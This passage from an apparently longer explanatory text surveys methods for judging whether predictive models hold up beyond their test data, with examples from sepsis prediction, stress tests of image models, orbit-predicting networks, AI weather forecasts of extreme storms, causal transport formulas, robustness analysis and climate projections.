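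Patients also differ between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC in external validations has ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. A single external test, whether its result is good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform at another hospital.

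Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while the second is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, but also many false alarms and large differences between institutions. It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

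A model can have a good AUC and still raise many false alarms, because AUC does not depend on how common the illness is. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of patients with sepsis and 20 per cent of those without it. If 7 per cent of patients have sepsis, 23 per cent of the alerts are correct. In a hospital where 2 per cent have it, the AUC could be the same, but only 8 per cent of the alerts would be correct, and staff might start to ignore them.

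### Stress tests

External validation has to wait for data from a new place. A *stress test* checks a model on inputs that someone has chosen or altered to expose a particular weakness. D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds:

| Kind of stress test | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Score each group in the test data separately | A skin-disease model's accuracy for each skin type |
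| Shifted | Change the data in a specific way | Photographs of eyes from a type of camera not used in training |
| Contrastive | Change one detail and compare the outputs | Replace "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence about a doctor |

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model on the same photographs with the same method, varying only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones.

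Because the copies' scores vary widely, a developer could choose one that handles pixelation better without giving up ordinary accuracy. But the average is low, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, even the best of 50 would get only about 25 per cent of the pixelated photographs right. Doing much better would require changing the training, for example by including pixelated photographs.

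A larger model, first trained on 300 million images, scored 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs, and the spread between its copies fell to 0.8 points. But on photographs with altered contrast, its copies varied more than the smaller model's did. More data made the model more accurate but did not make its copies respond alike to every change.

Stress tests cover only the changes someone thinks of. Like any held-out test, they also become less reliable if developers keep retraining a model until it passes.

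### What a model has learned

A model that learned the law behind its data could apply that law to new problems. The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions well by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity.

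They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems. On held-out systems it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's formula is:

force ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the method could find it.

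They also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. They repeatedly trained the model on small invented datasets in which the answer depended only on the state of the solar system (its masses, relative positions and velocities). A model that had learned to represent orbits in terms of those quantities should give similar answers for similar states, but this one often didn't.

Models of the board game Othello did poorly on the probe too. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right, which was what its original task required. Othello models that did better on the probe also did better on new tasks, such as judging who had more pieces, which suggests the probe measures something useful.

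Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that design choices explained much of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see. Under Newton's laws, two are enough for a short time step Δt:

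next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A model given only two positions represented the gravitational force almost exactly in its internal calculations. A model given 100 positions represented the force less well but captured the shape of the ellipse almost exactly. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Anyone choosing between the two by held-out error would therefore choose the model that had learned Kepler's ellipses.

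That would be the right choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind. But an ellipse cannot describe a spacecraft that fires its engine, whereas Newton's law still applies once the engine's thrust is added. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Their evidence also comes from reading quantities out of the network, and Vafa and colleagues point out that this does not show which quantities the model uses.

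### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and the most dangerous storms may be stronger than any in that record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, recreated this situation by removing strong storms from the training data of the model FourCastNet, then testing it on 20 real Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. Lower air pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 storms in their data have pressures below 970 hectopascals.

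| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All tropical storms of Category 3 or above removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean region only | Worse than with all the data, but many storms in that region still fell well below 970 |

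The second row rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. When forecasts began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, the model trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet its forecasts of global weather were as accurate as the other models', so the usual overall score would not have revealed the problem.

The last row suggests that the model could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. A follow-up paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), calls this *translocation*, as opposed to *extrapolation* from weaker events. It tests three AI models on the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, when an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell over the area around the city in 12 hours. The highest such average for that area in the models' training data was 33 millimetres.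 Five days ahead, two of the models predicted more than 50 millimetres, and the third predicted less than 33.

The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned from those storms, and none that the successful forecasts were the extrapolation they appear to be. This evidence is less direct than in the hurricane experiment, because these larger models would have cost too much to retrain from scratch without the similar storms. The models may therefore forecast a record for one city better than a storm stronger than any of its kind anywhere.

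Newer AI models do better in some respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN model forecast the storm's location better than the ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the ensemble's forecasts were closer. A storm's path depends largely on winds across a wide area, which are common even when the storm is rare, so the training data contain many more examples relevant to the path than to the peak wind.

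More suitable training data may improve intensity forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system also trained on a dedicated cyclone database predicted intensity better than specialised physics-based models. Neither of these comparisons removed strong storms from the training data, so they don't show whether the newer models can extrapolate.

### Reasoning from one population to another

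Sometimes people know how a new population differs from the old one but have no outcomes from it. In *External Validity* (2014), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out when causal findings can transfer without a new experiment. In the simplest case, the populations differ only in the mix of some characteristic z, such as age:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

P refers to the population in the original trial, P\* to the new population, x to the treatment and y to the outcome. The formula weights each group's result in the trial by that group's share of the new population.

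| Age group | Gain in recovery rate from a drug | Share of trial patients | Share of patients in the new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 20 points | 80% | 30% |
| 60 and over | 5 points | 20% | 70% |
| Average gain | | 17 points | 9.5 points |

A doctor who expected the trial's average gain in the new town would overestimate the benefit by almost 80 per cent.

The formula is valid only if the drug works equally well on people of the same age in both places. If many older people in the new town take another medicine that blocks the drug, the true gain could be well below 9.5 points, and nobody could tell this from the trial data. The trial must also include every age group found in the new town. If nobody over 80 took part, there is no result for that group to reweight, just as FourCastNet had no strong storms in its training data.

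Adjusting for the wrong characteristic can make an estimate less accurate. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a study records people's language skills, which rise with age, instead of age itself. If two cities have the same mix of ages but one teaches languages better, the treatment would work equally well in both, so reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers to draw a causal diagram and mark which parts differ between populations. Their rules then show which formula to use, or that no formula can recover the answer from the available data. The diagram depends on knowledge of the subject, and a missing arrow can invalidate the result.

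### When different models agree

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote about a related difficulty, that of modelling populations too complicated to describe in full. He recommended building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they shared, a method called *robustness analysis*. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. For example, he used three different models to derive the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wide range of conditions.

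Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models shows a result to be true only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. It is also hard to tell whether models are independent, since people who study the same subject tend to make the same assumptions.

In models of herd immunity, lasting differences in people's susceptibility lower the threshold whether they follow a gamma distribution or some other curve, so the direction of the effect is robust. But all of these models assume that the differences last, so their agreement could not have shown that this assumption was wrong.

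Levins replied that a robust result depends on the assumptions the models share, which need separate evidence. Robustness analysis is therefore more limited, but it can still show which simplifications don't affect the result, and so which remaining assumptions most need checking.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Thompson and Smith distinguish *weather-like* tasks from *climate-like* tasks. In a weather-like task, such as forecasting tomorrow's rain, people can repeatedly compare forecasts with what happens. After a few years of daily forecasts, a forecaster can say how accurate the forecasts are at each range and in each season. In a climate-like task, such as forecasting the temperature in 2100, the outcome arrives too late to help with the decision.

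Knowing when a forecast contains no useful information also helps. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money. For a heatwave in Pakistan, the forecasts were reliable several days ahead, so the charities could act on them. When a forecast is uninformative, they can set it aside and spend the time on social and practical considerations.

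For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend that experts judge how far reality could depart from the model. Their example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For the report's highest-emission scenario, the models' 90 per cent range for warming by the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8 degrees. Taken literally, this left a 10 per cent chance of warming outside the range. But the IPCC's experts knew that the models might share faults, so they called the range only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a chance of at least 66 per cent. Thompson and Smith treat this as about two-thirds, which leaves about a one-third chance of warming outside the range.

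If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and the original range has a two-thirds chance of holding the outcome, a range with a 90 per cent chance would have to be about 1.7 times as wide, running from roughly 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. Someone designing a sea wall might build it higher after seeing the wider range. These figures are at the cautious end of the judgement, because "at least 66 per cent" also allows a higher chance, which would require less widening. The IPCC's 2021 report relied less on the raw spread of the models and combined their results with observed warming and other evidence.

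Expert judgement can be wrong too, and nobody can check this judgement until the end of the century. But using the models' range unchanged would also be a judgement that their structure is perfect, and Thompson and Smith observe that people can often show this to be false. Experts can at least check how well a model reproduces the past. A good match is limited evidence that the model is adequate, since its builders may have adjusted it to fit, but a poor match can be strong evidence that it is inadequate. Thompson and Smith also expect experts to find models of intermediate complexity the easiest to assess.

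### Adequate for which decision

Whether a model passes a test depends on its intended use. The FGN weather model may be adequate for deciding which stretch of coast to warn, but not for estimating the storm's wind strength when it arrives. People testing a model's adequacy for purpose therefore need to specify the quantity to be predicted, the conditions of use and the largest acceptable error before anyone sees the results.

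How large an error is acceptable depends on the decision the model is used to make. Suppose protecting a warehouse costs £1 million and prevents a loss of £20 million if a flood comes. Protection is worthwhile on average if the chance of a flood exceeds 5 per cent. A model that gives 30 per cent when the true chance is 20 per cent still leads to the right decision. A model that gives 3 per cent when the true chance is 8 per cent has a smaller error but leads to the wrong decision.

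The choice of method depends mainly on what data are available and what is likely to change.

| Situation | Suitable method | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The records include contrasting conditions | Differential split-sample test | Future conditions lie outside the records |
| A new site can supply outcomes | External validation | The next site differs again |
| People can list the changes that matter | Stress tests | A change nobody listed |
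| The model will face new kinds of task, and the underlying law is known | Probe of what it has learned | The model fails for some other reason |
| The main danger is an event beyond the records | Retraining without the strongest events | The real event involves a different process |
| The new population's make-up is known but its outcomes aren't | Transport formula | An unrecorded difference changes the effect |
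| Several simplified models are plausible | Robustness analysis | The models share a false assumption |
| The outcome will come too late to check | Expert correction of the model's range | The experts misjudge the model's faults |
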